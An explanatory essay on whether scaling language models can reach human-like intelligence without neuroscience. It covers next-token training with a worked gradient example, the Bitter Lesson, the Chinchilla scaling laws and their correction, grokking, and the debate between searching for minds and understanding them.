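# Can scaling on language reach human-like intelligence without neuroscience?

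## What the claim says

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a large mathematical function in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further on instructions, people's preferences and tasks with checkable answers. Much of the progress since about 2018 has come from scaling, which means using larger models, more training data and more computation. Very little of that progress drew on theories of how the human brain produces sentences.

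Some researchers and commentators think that training large networks on human language, and keeping whatever works, is enough to reproduce human intelligence without a theory of the brain. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) describes a wave of commercial investment based on this approach, which he considers too narrow. Kevin Kelly gives a popular version of the reasoning in The Technium. He argues that a grammar book is enough to build a sentence but a paragraph takes logic, so a trillion words of human writing contain a great deal of logic.

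In 2017, by contrast, Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training and a co-founder of DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, expected AI to benefit from the study of the brain. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, his review with three co-authors (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), starts from the premise that the space of possible designs for human-level AI is vast and that working designs are probably very rare. The brain is the only existing proof that such a design is possible, so it makes sense to look there. They expected neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and help researchers decide where to spend effort. If a technique does not yet perform well but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to persist with it.

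They followed the vision scientist David Marr in separating a system's goal, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. They cared mainly about the first two and did not propose copying the brain cell by cell. They considered biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement".

Then language models took off, largely without guidance from neuroscience. Hassabis described the change in October 2023 at *Research on Intelligence in the Age of AI*, a panel held by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. He said he had realised four or five years earlier, as scaling laws (regular improvement with model size, data and computation) began to hold, that AI systems were diverging from the brain. He would once have debated whether machines needed bodies or simulated worlds to learn abstract concepts. "It just turns out, there is this other way to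 do it", he said, and he compared the internet to the coal and oil that happened to be in the ground for the Industrial Revolution.

That is now a common reading of events. *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain* (Woods, 2026), an August profile from MIT's computer science laboratory, quotes the graduate student Christopher Wang as saying that Hassabis and others have "backed off" the 2017 position, and that the field reached intelligent systems while it "completely bypassed" the principles of human language processing. Even if Hassabis has stopped relying on the brain for ideas, he does not claim that scaling alone is enough. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview from earlier in the year, he calls that an open empirical question and says a few more breakthroughs may be necessary.

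### Three claims in one

"Human-like intelligence" can mean intelligence as capable as a person's, or intelligence that works the way a person's does. People who make the popular argument shift from one meaning to the other, and often add that the machine explains the mind. It helps to separate these three claims, because different findings would settle them.

The capability claim is that AI can reach human-level ability through scale and trial and error, without knowledge of how the brain works. It would be true if a system developed this way could do the full range of human cognitive work. Hassabis's severe test for part of that range is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The claim would be false if larger models and new designs kept failing for years at some ordinary human ability, until engineers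 borrowed the missing mechanism from neuroscience. A short plateau would not be enough, since somebody might still find the mechanism by trial and error.

The convergence claim is that the resulting systems come to compute in much the way brains do. Nastase, Zada and colleagues defend it for language in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026). They hold that brains and language models both represent sounds, grammar and meaning together, as patterns of activity across large populations of units. Researchers would have strong evidence for convergence if they found matching steps in a model and in the brain, and if disrupting those steps in either one caused the same kinds of mistake. Evidence that a model and a person reach the same answers by different steps would count against it.

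A correlation between the two would not settle the question. Researchers often measure brain alignment, which is how well a model's internal activity predicts recordings from a brain. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) argue against relying too heavily on these scores in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* In The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gives a reason for caution. Her team found units in an image-recognition network that fired only for particular objects, but when they traced the flow of information, they found that those units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things. If a unit's response can mislead researchers about its role in one network, similar responses in two very different systems can mislead them too.

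The explanation claim is that building such systems tells us how the brain or mind works. It would be true if someone learned a principle from a model, stated it, used it to predict something nobody had yet measured in the brain, and confirmed the prediction. It would be false if researchers fully understood a capable model and everything they learned applied only to that model. So far, researchers have made many predictions with models but drawn few principles from them. According to Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, models based on language models predict the brain's responses to language with high accuracy, but that accuracy comes from a mass of learned parameters that nobody can read as a theory.

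The capability claim can hold while the other two fail. Electricity is a useful precedent, and Tomaso Poggio, who chaired the CBMM panel, used it there. Volta built his battery in 1800, and within about twenty years there were electric motors and generators. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism came much later. (Poggio was making a case for theory, which in the end powered the revolution further.)

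On the same panel, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came close to accepting only the claim about capability. For fifty years he had believed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer did. Digital networks can run as many identical copies and pack more knowledge into fewer weights. He suspected that they are a better form of intelligence that uses too much energy to have evolved, and that new advances in AI may reveal little about the brain. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was just as confident about capability but leaned towards convergence, citing mounting evidence that networks and brains learn more similar representations than one would expect.

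The essayist Gwern Branwen, a firm believer in scaling, writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that deep learning has given neuroscience tools and good predictive models but practically no major insight. He finds this strange and asks how it can be.

Explanation can also partly succeed where convergence fails. Hinton thinks language models have shown that language does not have to be innate. That result concerns what a learner can pick up from examples, so it holds even if children learn differently. Futrell and Mahowald take a similar middle position in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They argue that the models bear on basic questions about language and learning, but that linguists still need their theories.

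### Predicting the next word

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("running" may become "run" and "ning"). At each point in the text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next.

In this example, the model is given "She put the kettle on the" and has to predict the last word, "stove". Real vocabularies are huge, but this one has only four candidates, with invented probabilities.

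| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| stove (true word) | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.31 |
| floor | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.19 |
| moon | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Training adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss. For one prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true word, here −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. If the model had been certain of "stove", the loss would have been −ln(1), which is zero. If it had been so confident in other words that it gave "stove" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would have been much higher, about 4.6.

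The next step is to change the weights. The network's last layer gives each word a score, and the word's probability is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of e raised to each word's score. This formula lets us calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each score. For a wrong word, the slope is its probability, which is 0.50 for "table". For the true word, it is the probability minus one, which is −0.80 for "stove".

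Suppose the last layer has 20 units, each with an activity of 0.5, and a separate weight connects each unit to each word's score. The slope for a weight is the slope for that word's score times the unit's activity. For each weight leading to "stove", the slope is −0.80 × 0.5 = −0.40. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, each weight leading to "stove" rises by 0.04 and each weight leading to "table" falls by 0.025. Over 20 units, this raises the score of "stove" by 20 × 0.04 × 0.5, which is the 0.40 shown in the table. The probability of "stove" rises to 0.31 and the loss falls to about 1.17.

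Weights in earlier layers change too. Backpropagation finds a slope for each of them by applying the same calculus backwards through the network. In practice, engineers average the slopes over many examples, take much smaller steps, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

Nobody tells the model what a kettle or a plural is. But a verb such as "were" has to agree with a subject that may be many words back, and a network that retains no information about that subject will predict the verb less well and have a higher loss. Nastase and colleagues argue that prediction at scale pushes models in this way to learn grammar, meaning and context as well as surface statistics. People write the training rule, but they have to discover afterwards what procedure the trained network follows. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language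 model researcher at Harvard, compares this to growing tomatoes, since you can water the plant and weed around it without knowing how it works.

### Two searches, neither of them brute force

When people say that trial and error produced language models, they may mean gradient descent, which searches over the weights of one network. They may also mean the work of researchers, who try out designs, datasets and training methods and keep the ones that do well. On the CBMM panel, Pietro Perona of Caltech described this research as about 50,000 very smart people "trying things out and seeing what comes out".

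Comparisons with evolution tend not to distinguish the two. *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, by Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, describes training a language model as very fast evolution. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, but disputes it as a forecast. In that comparison, humans write an "outer algorithm", such as gradient descent, which finds an "inner algorithm", the trained model, much as evolution found the brain. This leaves out most of what the 50,000 people are doing.

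Strictly, brute force means trying every candidate, which is hopeless for a neural network. A toy network with 1,000 weights, each allowed only two values, already has about 10^301 possible settings. Hassabis gives a similar figure, 10^300, for the number of shapes an average protein could take, and notes that checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Gradient descent doesn't try every setting. At each step it calculates which way to move all the weights at once, which is possible because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the loss. Branwen's newsletter *May 2021 News* (2021) makes this smoothness part of a speculative theory of intelligence, in which searching such smooth landscapes is the best way to find the programs that make up intelligence.

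Researchers have no gradient to follow when they choose what to try, so they narrow the options with earlier results, bits of theory and hunches. Sutskever remarked on the panel that correct top-down ideas let a laboratory reduce its search space. Neuroscience could supply such ideas, and Hassabis and colleagues wanted it to do so in 2017. Whether or not it does, gradient descent itself uses no theory of the brain. It can use brain data if someone trains a model on recordings, as researchers described in an article in The Transmitter do when they "brain-tune" language models. So "without neuroscience" is about how researchers choose what to try, and the success of gradient descent cannot show on its own that ideas about the brain didn't influence their choices.

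### Two meanings of reverse-engineering

People also say that AI "reverse-engineers" intelligence, again using one word for two activities. Hassabis uses it for learning from data. He says video models reverse-engineer a kind of intuitive physics from a few billion videos. In this sense, a language model reverse-engineers the people who wrote its training text, using only that text.

In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), the neuroscientist James DiCarlo defines reverse engineering as working backwards from measurements of a functioning system to a model of how it works. In his field, vision, scientists recorded how neurons respond to images and how quickly and accurately people recognise them. Some researchers then built layered networks whose units responded like the recorded neurons, and trained them on tasks that people do well. DiCarlo credits this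 combination for the leap in machine vision in 2012. He contrasts it with "forward engineering", which ignores the brain, and in 2018 he thought either approach could still succeed first. He listed using language to communicate and writing poetry among the things that no artificial system could do at the time. Language models now do both, and they were developed mostly through forward engineering.

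That supports the capability claim, but it supports convergence much less because, as DiCarlo himself says, many different algorithms might account for the same layer of human intelligence. For example, a child and a pocket calculator both answer 56 to seven times eight, but the child remembers a table while the calculator runs a binary circuit. Someone would have to look inside them to discover this difference, because no collection of their answers would reveal it.

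Looking inside may still not bring understanding. Wang hopes for a "digital twin" of the brain, a simulation that researchers would train on the brain's own inputs and outputs. He contrasts this with the old dream of writing down what the brain does with pencil and paper. Such a twin could be accurate but as hard to understand as the brain itself. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* makes this complaint about AI models of the brain in general, saying that scientists who could not understand the brain now have a model they cannot understand either.

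People hold four views on these claims. One group thinks general methods and more computation will keep beating designs that people derive from theory, including theories of the brain. A second thinks people have written down enough of their thinking for a network to recover it from text. A third, which includes Adam Marblestone in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, expects the brain to have methods that AI still lacks, above all the inborn signals that train the brain. David Siegel, a hedge fund founder who sat on the CBMM panel, agrees with many cognitive scientists that a machine can look intelligent without explaining the mind, much as a model can predict the motion of the stars without a theory of gravity.

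## The case for search over understanding

Hassabis and his co-authors took the brain's existence as a reason to study it. People who expect general methods and more computation to keep working best conclude instead that we should imitate evolution, because it produced the brain without any theory of intelligence.

A commenter in *What are some open exposition problems in AI* paraphrases Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, as saying that we can get a mind by building it or by searching for it. In this paraphrase, deep learning (training networks with many layers) looks like searching. The commenter adds that the two lie on a spectrum, with gradient descent on large networks well towards the searching end.

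The argument for search goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by keeping whatever worked, without understanding intelligence.
2. In AI, general methods that use more computation have ended up beating methods that people built by hand from their own knowledge.
3. When researchers give a network more weights, data and computation, its loss falls by an amount they can predict.
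4. When the data are hard and varied enough, a network can only keep lowering its loss by finding general solutions.
5. So researchers who keep scaling general methods will reach human-level intelligence, and they don't need to understand the brain to do it.

The conclusion is the capability claim, whose supporters disagree about how much people still have to invent. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. On the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, people still have to find the right algorithms, in effect replicating a mammal's brain module by module, and each module then improves with scale. Branwen had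 come to accept the strong version, but neuroscience would matter a great deal if the weak one were true.

### What evolution proves

Evolution shows that a process with no understanding can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard that is. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) explains why. Even if evolution produced intelligent life on only one planet in a trillion, everyone asking how hard it was would live on a planet where it had happened, so they would see what we see whether the odds were high or low.

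Better evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses solve problems too, and their ancestors split from ours long before any of the three lineages had much of a brain. Human existence didn't depend on clever octopuses, so they are a fairer sample of what evolution tends to produce. But they support the argument only for the kind of intelligence other animals have, because full human language seems to have evolved only once.

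### The Bitter Lesson

The second premise comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) says that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, massive search through possible moves beat the world champion in 1997, outdoing programs built on human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

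Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two years, and a researcher makes a program ten times as efficient by building in knowledge by hand. Cheaper computers will deliver the same tenfold gain in under seven years, and about a thousandfold gain in twenty. The hand-built knowledge also tends to make the program more complicated and harder to scale. Sutton accepts that it helps at first, which is why researchers keep using it. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build in only the methods that can discover them.

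People can argue about which cases fit this historical pattern. The methods that won also needed a good deal of human insight. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. Before training, engineers set a network's weights to random numbers. If the numbers are too large, the activity grows from layer to layer until training fails. Engineers can prevent this by dividing the numbers by a suitable constant.

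Suppose each unit in a neural network adds up 100 inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size 1. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the total is typically about 10 (the square root of 100). Each layer multiplies the typical size by 10, so after ten layers it is around ten billion. If engineers divide every starting weight by 10, the typical size stays near 1. This fix takes one line of code, but it came some six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943.

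So trial and error did not do everything, but that insight concerned the arithmetic of layered sums, not the brain. Convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image, is a harder case for anyone who wants to leave neuroscience out. Sutton names it as one of the few ideas built into modern vision networks. Kunihiko Fukushima's early convolutional network, from 1980, borrowed its layout from studies of the visual cortex.

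Sutton is also less sure than many of his admirers that language models illustrate his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous computation but pointed out that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake he wrote about.

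### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton's lesson only says that more computation wins eventually. Scaling laws say by how much, at least for the loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the finite data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, partly because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their models.

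Some of the constants Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the published graphs and refitted the formula (*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, 2024). The original constants matched the points poorly, and the stated error margins were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

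| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

DeepMind had two models that make a good worked example. Gopher was large and had read relatively little. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights but had read nearly five times as much text, and the two took similar amounts of computation to train. The corrected constants give these predictions:

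| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Total, with E = 1.8172 | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla, the smaller model, was predicted to outperform Gopher, and it did. The original constants give the same prediction by a wider margin. An earlier scaling law from OpenAI, also a smooth curve, had encouraged laboratories to use most of their extra computation to make models larger, so Gopher and several of its contemporaries were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

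According to the formula, halving the loss from limited size takes about 7.3 times as many weights, and halving the loss from limited data takes about 6.6 times as many tokens. Computation grows roughly with the product of the two, so halving Chinchilla's remaining distance from E would take nearly 50 times as much computation. The third premise is therefore sound within the range that researchers have tested, but the returns diminish steeply.

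### What a fall in loss means

Chinchilla predicts text only slightly better than Gopher. It typically assigns the true next token a probability of about 13.9%, compared with about 13.5% for Gopher. Yet on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

Branwen explains how such a small change can matter. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit (the information in a coin toss) to its prediction error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character. A human reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it hardly affects the average. Mistakes about whether someone in a story is alive or dead are even rarer and affect it even less. By this reasoning, a model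 makes large gains early by learning spelling and common phrases, and most of what we call intelligence lies in the last small improvements.

That explains why a small fall in loss can bring a new ability, but it doesn't predict which one. Branwen asks what a successor to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would learn if its loss fell by another 30%. He says he doesn't know and that, as far as he knows, nobody else does. He also overestimated the improvement that came with GPT-3's striking new ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. He says GPT-3 roughly halved the loss of its predecessor GPT-2, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural ones. In the same units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter, though the two figures come from different test texts.

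Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right 70% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At 95% per digit, that rises to about 77%. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent leaps in ability come from such all-or-nothing scoring.

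Branwen's boldest inference is that no one could deny understanding to a model that predicted every text as well as a person, a level he puts at about 0.7 bits per character. But when Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) had people and language models guess the next token in ordinary web text, the people did worse than even quite small versions of GPT-3, which were plainly less capable than people. A model can predict better on average by knowing thousands of names, formats and stock phrases slightly better than anyone does, while still failing at the rare places in a text that require thought. Perfect prediction might well require everything Branwen lists, but a model doesn't need all of that to beat people's average.

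### Why a large network might find the general rule

The fourth premise needs a mechanism, since a large network could memorise its training data instead. Branwen's best guess, based on several lines of research, is that a large network contains a vast number of small sub-models, each a partial way of predicting the data. Sub-models that memorise examples or pick up superficial patterns are the easiest to learn, so they dominate early in training. As the data grow more varied, these sub-models have to store ever more exceptions, and eventually a sub-model with the general rule predicts better while storing less.

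He uses addition as an example, guessing that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding. There are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers below 100, so memorising them all would take less space than the general method. But there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and ten billion below 100,000. Memorising that many would take far more space, so the simplest accurate sub-model is one that adds.

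What GPT-3 learned about addition lay somewhere between a memorised table of sums and a general rule. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), after showing it some worked examples. It added two-digit numbers perfectly, but it was right only about 80% of the time with three digits, 25% with four and 9% with five. It hadn't just memorised the three-digit sums, since the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of them and found only 17. But the accuracy of someone who has learned to carry doesn't fall so sharply as the numbers get longer. Branwen blames some of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic on the way it split numbers into tokens.

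The clearest view of one method replacing another comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition that wraps round to zero at 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, which it soon memorised while failing on the rest. Much later in training, it began getting nearly all the others right too. The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add by rotating. This method had developed gradually while memorised answers still dominated the output. A penalty on large weights, which the researchers had built into the training, then removed the memorised answers.

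That is close to the contest Branwen describes, including the penalty for bloat. But it was a toy network that saw the same few thousand sums over and over, and the sums followed one simple rule. Language models see much of their text only once or a few times, and most of what people write about has no such rule. For richer tasks, Branwen points to experiments with software agents learning to play video games. Agents trained on a few hundred levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen.

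Variety clearly helps, but the premise that it forces a general solution is too strong. Branwen himself had doubted it, because the useful signal might have needed more text than exists, or the network might have kept absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were not fatal. The later record, covered in a section below, is much stronger evidence than he had, but it shows only that the method works, not that every solution it finds is general.

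### Is there a trick to find?

Zack M. Davis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, described the opposite ideal early in 2026. His *What Even Is This Timeline* is the first in a series of posts about the AI company Anthropic's description of the character it wants its model Claude to have. Davis wrote that a serious plan for safe AI would rest on a deep understanding of both intelligence and human values. Its "masters of mind-engineering" would know what every part of the brain does and could write code that does the same work "in purer form".

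Davis didn't expect anyone to manage this soon. He called it completely intractable, and what unsettles him is that powerful AI arrived without it. In his telling, engineers became very good at fitting flexible networks to data while learning nothing important about general intelligence that Ray Solomonoff had not known in the 1960s. (Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer can carry it out in full.)

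In March 2026, a reader's comment on Davis's next post in the series, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, argued that a cleaner way of building minds was never available. Early AI researchers hoped to get intelligence from formal rules that transform symbols, much as a compiler turns a program into machine instructions. But a robot fetching a jug of milk from the fridge has to start from raw images of a hallway and stairs, and people could not write rules that turn those images into the right symbols. The commenter credits the core of this point to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI.

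The commenter then compares the mind to office software. The computer scientist Alan Kay complained that Microsoft's Windows and Office together run to something like 400 million lines of code, and he blamed bad engineering. TeX, a typesetting program, does much of what Word does with a tiny fraction of the code. The commenter used to agree with Kay but now thinks TeX is small because it makes users follow strict rules. Word lets people put anything anywhere, as they could on a real desk, and supporting all those possibilities takes more code. A mind has to cope with an even less orderly world, so it needs a huge store of ad hoc knowledge.

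On this view there is a compact description of a language model, but it describes the training. Engineers can write down the network's design and its prediction objective in a few hundred lines of code, while GPT-3, the result, is 175 billion numbers. The same would go for the brain. If we fully understood it, the commenter thinks, we would know what each region learns to do and which other regions feed it, and little beyond that. There would be no master algorithm to extract. (The comment also offers a theory of sleep and memory, which belongs with the discussion of learning below.)

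As the commenter points out, mapping the brain may not reveal how its abilities arose. If we knew nothing about how GPT worked and studied it by recording which parts became active and knocking parts out, we might label one area "animals" and still be no nearer to discovering that the whole thing came from predicting text. Researchers have found a patch of the brain that responds to Pokémon in people who grew up with the game, though it obviously didn't evolve for that purpose.

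Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. The commenter notes that 400 million is also about the number of weights in a small GPT model and doubts that this is a coincidence. It probably is, because lines of code and weights are not comparable units and language models vary more than a thousandfold in size. The short description also leaves out the training data, and nobody could recreate GPT-3 from the code alone.

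Several replies in the thread disputed the central claim. One pointed out that researchers sometimes find clean structure in a messy network, such as in how it represents the days of the week. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models represent the seven days as points around a circle, so that "two days after Monday" corresponds to moving part of the way around it. The person replying conceded that most of GPT-2 remains a murky mess. The original commenter accepted that people can understand individual pieces, and denied only that there had been a far more legible way to build the whole system.

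Another reply turned the Word example around. Programmers could only write Word because it reuses a number of simple, powerful ideas, such as standard ways of breaking text into parts and storing it. Most of the clutter matters only locally, and someone who knows the main ideas can change the program almost at will. This seems to me the better account of Word, and it exposes a gap in the argument. That a mind must contain a great many facts and habits is hard to dispute. It doesn't follow that the reasoning that uses them is equally sprawling. (The same reply does grant that nobody can yet build a language model by hand, or understand an arbitrary section of one.)

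Training may have principles of its own, too. In *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, Poggio (2026) also starts from the observation that deep learning works astonishingly well and nobody fundamentally understands why. He treats this as a natural phenomenon that needs explaining, as the Sun's energy once did, and looks for the principles behind it. Even if he finds them, the commenter could still be right that the contents of a trained network have no short summary.

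The comment leaves neuroscience more to do than its tone suggests. The commenter grants that we could learn what each brain region is trained to predict or achieve and how the regions train one another. Those are facts about a training procedure, which the commenter considers worth knowing. If the brain's procedure is better than ours in some respect, there is a trick for neuroscience to find.

### Brains as products of blind fitting

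Neuroscientists have made a similar case about the brain. *Direct Fit to Nature*, by Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein (2020), describes evolution as a blind fitting process and proposes that the brain also learns by something like brute-force fitting. In this account, the brain adjusts an enormous number of connections until they fit the world well enough to guide action, rather than extracting a few simple rules from experience, as scientists have usually hoped to find. Nastase is also the lead author of the 2026 defence of convergence in language.

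Hasson's team bases its argument on the difference between interpolation (filling in between known cases) and extrapolation (going beyond them). A very flexible curve fitted to thousands of measurements taken between 0 and 10 can be accurate throughout that range without containing the formula that produced them, but it may be wildly wrong at 20. Statisticians traditionally distrusted such curves because they can fit noise as well as signal. The team replies that a learner that samples the world densely enough rarely has to extrapolate, and a flexible fit is then robust and useful. A face-recognition network trained on millions of varied photographs can handle a new face without any rule that a person could read.

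On this account, brains and artificial neural networks are complex, but both develop from simple things: an objective, a network's layout and a rule for changing its connections. Hasson and his co-authors accept that people can extrapolate, as physicists do when they apply an equation to a distant star, but they think this explicit reasoning rests on a much larger base of direct fitting.

*Direct Fit to Nature* is a theoretical paper that interprets existing results rather than reporting a new experiment. If it is right, networks and brains resemble each other in how they came about. That resemblance is not enough to establish the convergence claim, because two systems produced by blind fitting can still compute in quite different ways. The amount of experience also matters, because dense sampling describes a language model's training better than it describes a child's exposure to language.

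### Evolution had a bigger budget

An old objection to this argument is that laboratories lack the resources for a blind search like evolution's. The March 2026 commenter recalls that people once commonly ruled out human-level AI this century for this reason. Attempts to evolve programs by random mutation had failed, because mutations usually broke the program and the score didn't show which part needed changing.

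In a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23, according to the figure Branwen quotes. Even a training run ten thousand times larger would fall short of evolution's total by a factor of about thirty trillion.

But gradient descent makes far more progress per operation than mutation does. An animal's life provides roughly one piece of information for natural selection, the number of descendants it left. Backpropagation computes how a slight change to each weight would affect the network's error, using only about three times the computation of running the network once. In a network with 175 billion weights, a small random change typically moves only about 1/400,000 (one over the square root of the number of weights) as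 far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the network worse. Much of evolution also went into things like immune systems and digestion, which a laboratory can skip.

Gradient descent is also more like a person's lifetime of learning than like evolution. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so evolution can't have set those connections one by one. It produced a system that learns, and each person's experience then shapes the connections. In AI, researchers design the system that learns, which is why Byrnes objects to equating training with evolution.

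A narrower objection remains, which I find harder to dismiss. Evolution's vast search may have produced an unusually good learner, with inborn drives and learning rules that researchers have not yet discovered. Researchers can test far fewer designs, although they can reason about what to try next. Language models avoid part of this problem because they learn from text written by people whose brains evolution had already shaped.

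## The case that text holds enough to recover human thought

A network that learns to predict human writing might recover some of what evolution built into the brain. Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of this argument in a March 2023 interview, after Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a system trained to predict what people write could match people but never surpass them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that this is statistics, but said that to compress the statistics of human writing, a model has to work out the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce them.

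A story might read, "Anna put her keys in the drawer and went out. Ben moved them to the shelf. Anna came back and looked for her keys in the". The keys are on the shelf, and "shelf" is also the more recent word. A model can predict "drawer" by keeping what Anna believes separate from what is true. A simple rule such as "name the first place mentioned" would also work here, but it fails if Anna watched Ben through the window. Human writing contains a great many passages where someone acts on a mistaken belief, and they differ in so many ways that any simple rule fails somewhere. As in Branwen's point about addition, once the passages vary enough, a model of what people believe takes less space than a list of exceptions.

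Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction with how brains learn. On this account, a brain learns by predicting its own sense-data, and the best way to predict what a tiger will look and sound like next is to know things about tigers. Nobody concludes from this that people are merely sense-data predictors. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model's abilities must be limited because it only predicts the next word.

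Sutskever also argued that a model that understands how ordinary people's characters lead to their behaviour could extrapolate to what a person of far greater insight would do, even if no such person has ever lived. This is a much larger claim than the one about Anna's keys, because there is no text to check the answer against during training.

### Why words are good material

These arguments depend on language being a reasonably good record of the world. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), the psychologists Gary Lupyan and Martin Zettersten and the philosopher Hunter Gentry argue that it is an unusually good one, and they point to two of its properties.

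One reason text may hold enough to recover human thought is that words are compact. A number word such as "seven" replaces a long comparison between collections of objects. Very few of us could have invented number words, though almost everyone learns them easily. People who grow up without them struggle to represent exact quantities, even when everyone around them counts. The other reason is that generations of people developed these abstractions. Someone who learns a language gets thousands of distinctions that others found useful, without having to rediscover them. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a powerful enough learner, whether a child or a network, acquires from language a compressed model of the world as people see it, including much of how things look and what causes what.

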